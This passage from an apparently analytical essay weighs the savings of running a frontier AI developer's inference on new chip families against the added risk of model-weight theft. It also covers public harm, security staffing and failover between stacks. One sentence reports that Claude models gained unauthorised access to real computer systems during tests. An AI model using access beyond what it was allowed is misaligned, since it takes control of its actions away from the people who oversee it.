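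Rapid growth makes it easier to move inference to a new chip family. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the company's spending quadruples annually. At that rate, three quarters of next year's spending will be for capacity beyond this year's. A developer growing that fast could run 40% of next year's inference on new chips without cancelling existing capacity, provided it had not already committed the money elsewhere.

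The 25% saving could also be wrong. If it were only 10%, near the bottom of the range in the published tests, the gross saving would be $448 million and the move would break even at 0.5 points. A single new stack would then roughly break even if half the risk were shared.

### The two assumptions that matter most

The inference share might be wrong by a factor of two. The loss from a theft and the added chance of one could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The next table varies the last two inputs and keeps the net saving before theft risk at $920 million. It shows the developer's average yearly gain in millions of dollars.

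| Loss from a theft | 0.1 points of added risk | 0.5 points | 1 point | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 910 | 870 | 820 | 620 |
| $50 billion | 870 | 670 | 420 | −580 |
| $200 billion | 720 | −80 | −1,080 | −5,080 |
| $500 billion | 420 | −1,580 | −4,080 | −14,080 |

If the move raises the chance of theft by half a percentage point, it saves money on average as long as a theft would cost the developer less than $184 billion. At one percentage point, the limit is $92 billion.

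A developer can influence the added risk. A well-protected stack on which the developer can check the software, the chip and the operator might belong in the 0.1-point column, where the savings exceed the added expected loss in every row of the table. A stack that an operator assembles in a hurry might belong in the 3-point column, where the savings don't cover the added expected loss even if a theft would cost $50 billion.

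Additional spending on security can therefore be worthwhile. If another $100 million a year cut the added risk from 1 percentage point to 0.5, average losses would fall by $250 million for a potential loss of $50 billion, and by $1 billion for one of $200 billion. But the measures have to work on the new stack, and the accelerators differ widely in which ones they support.

### How much a stolen model would cost its developer

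Sacra values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and estimates that the company's sales reached a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October 2026. A loss of $50 billion would be about 3% of that value, or seven and a half months of sales at that rate.

The loss from a theft could be much lower. Anthropic replaces its models every few months, so a stolen one soon falls behind. The thief would also need thousands of chips and skilled staff to run a trillion-parameter model for many users, and few large companies would knowingly buy answers from a stolen model.

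A theft could also cost far more. A rival could study the weights, train them further and build a product that takes customers away for years. Governments might restrict the developer's next model. Customers might also leave, and Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice.

Theft is also worth less when rivals have an easier way to copy the model. They can send it huge numbers of requests and train their own model on the answers, which Anthropic calls a distillation attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the company's own early estimate that its new defences have cut the data such rivals collect by around 90% to 99%. If it is right, stealing the weights has become more attractive to a rival that used to rely on distillation.

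RogerDearnaley similarly argued, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that the case for preventing theft gets stronger when Chinese companies can no longer distil the models. If so, the chance of an attempted theft and the loss from one, which are the two least certain inputs to the comparison, would rise together.

### Harm to people outside the company

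The $50 billion covers only the developer's loss. A thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or to help make a biological weapon. Most of the victims would have no connection to the developer.

Anthropic already worries about distilled models, which rivals have released without equally strong safeguards. A stolen model would be an exact copy. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in 2026 because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. Someone with the weights could run such a model without any filters.

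If the harm to the public matched the developer's $50 billion loss, the total loss would be $100 billion and the break-even point would fall from 1.8 to 0.9 points. With $450 billion of public harm, it would fall to 0.18 points. If the new stack adds half a point of risk, the move still saves the developer money, but it is bad for society when public harm exceeds $134 billion.

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own accounts leave out the largest harms even if victims sue. Sacra notes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed the company's insurance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's directors must consider the company's public-benefit purpose and the interests of the people it affects, as well as profit. This duty gives them a reason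 to count public harm but doesn't set a dollar value for it.

A developer can avoid part of that problem by setting a minimum security standard and refusing to put a model on any stack that falls below it, however much the stack would save. The standard should become stricter as models get more capable. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The theft of such a model could do more than $50 billion in damage.

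### When time and staff run out before money

Money doesn't seem to limit Anthropic's security work. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The assumed $200 million for a new stack is about 0.14% of that.

Anthropic nevertheless delayed a model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, EconoTimes reports. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym quotes him as saying the main purpose is to allow time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Both accounts probably refer to the same delay. Amodei said no security incident caused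 it, and according to Johnson the company may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

Anthropic hasn't linked the delay to its many kinds of chip, and a company with a single chip family might have needed one too. But the delay shows that even a very rich developer can't secure its weights as fast as it wants, and adding chip stacks gives the same security teams more work.

The cost to Anthropic of a six-week delay depends on how much the next model will earn. At $80 billion a year, the company sells about $9.2 billion of services in six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by an assumed 10%, the delay costs about $920 million in revenue. This happens to equal the developer's whole net saving for a year in the worked example, so securing a new stack could cancel out that saving if it delayed a model by six weeks.

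Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since research continues in the meantime. Both claims can be right, because one company can lose a lot of business from a pause that barely changes when the technology arrives.

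Staff are also scarce. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work. Inference teams include engineers who port models and tune kernels, so the company may have fewer people to support a new chip family while it wants stronger security on the chips it already uses.

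In an earlier, larger move, Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

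Half of the assumed $200 million would employ 100 specialists at $1 million each per year, about as many people as Anthropic moved in November. Few engineers know Trainium's runtime or AMD's firmware well enough to find a way to copy weights through it. AI agents can do some of the searching and testing, but the developer still needs people it trusts to judge the findings.

A company short of specialists should therefore compare projects by the expert time they need as well as by their cost. A new stack that saves $920 million may be a poor choice if the 100 people it needs could instead halve the risk of theft on the existing stacks. For a developer with four stacks and a 2.5% yearly risk, halving it would cut average losses by about $620 million a year if a theft costs $50 billion, and by about $2.5 billion a year if it costs $200 billion.

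### Leaving a compromised stack without an outage

A developer with several stacks can take its weights off one of them when engineers discover a serious flaw. The calculation so far omits this benefit and assumes that every extra stack only adds to theft risk.

A developer with a single stack has to choose between running on vulnerable machines and shutting down. At sales of $80 billion a year, a shutdown would cost Anthropic about $219 million a day. Managers facing that loss would want strong evidence of an attack before shutting down, and a thief could use the delay to copy the model.

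With four equal stacks and no spare capacity, shutting one down costs a quarter as much, or $55 million a day. If each stack normally runs at no more than 75% of its limit, the other three can carry the full load, and customers might notice nothing. The developer could then shut a stack down on suspicion alone.

Switching stacks reduces the risk of theft only through weaknesses specific to one stack, because the developer can't escape a flaw in Linux by moving to another Linux server. For *n* stacks to be as safe as one, switching would have to prevent a fraction 1 − 1/*n* of all thefts through stack-specific weaknesses, which is half for two stacks and three quarters for four.

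Those targets are hard to meet. Switching chips helps only if the developer learns of the weakness before the thief uses it, so it does not protect against flaws known only to the attacker or against most thefts by insiders. There is also little public evidence that large developers can switch quickly. Anthropic, for example, did not report moving any traffic between chips during Claude's 2025 faults. The ability to switch therefore probably offsets only part of the added risk.

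A developer could get more of the benefit by keeping a second stack ready without the secret weights. The developer would port and test its software and run less sensitive models on the second stack's chips. The key broker would release the key to decrypt the best model only in an emergency, so a thief who broke into the second stack at any other time would find no readable copy of that model. In an emergency, the developer would have to stop the less sensitive work, and it would need to have rehearsed loading the weights onto thousands of servers.

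This arrangement gives up most of the price saving, because the best model normally stays on the more expensive chips. Its main value is insurance against outages and known flaws. It also keeps the port up to date, which helps in negotiations with the first supplier.

### When capacity is worth more than a discount

A developer short of chips may gain more from an extra stack by serving more customers than by cutting costs. Anthropic's third quarter provides two rough ways to estimate the difference.

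According to Sacra, each dollar spent on computing that quarter corresponded to $1.72 of revenue. If another $1 billion of capacity earned revenue at the same rate, it would bring in $720 million more than it cost, before other expenses. A 25% discount on $1 billion of computing for existing work would save $250 million.

The average may overstate the return on the newest capacity. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs by about $4.3 billion, so each additional dollar of computing came with about $1.27 of additional revenue. At that rate, $1 billion of new capacity brings in about $270 million more than it costs, which is about the same as the discount.

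Neither ratio measures the revenue from the chips alone, because Anthropic used some of the additional computing for research that may bring in revenue later, and some of the added revenue probably came from better products. Still, both ratios suggest that during a shortage, adding chips at full price can be worth at least as much to a developer as getting cheaper chips for work it can already handle.

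Anthropic's own results are consistent with this. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a $974 million profit in the second. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme, Rijo reports. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Revenue grew by about 47% over the quarter, according to Nolan. The expensive capacity reduced Anthropic's margins, but the company could still run its business profitably on it.

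The value of that capacity could fall quickly. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open. If supply catches up with demand or customers leave, an extra stack would no longer add sales, and only lower prices could justify the risk. The stack would still cost an assumed $450 million a year in security risk and upkeep for as long as it held the weights.
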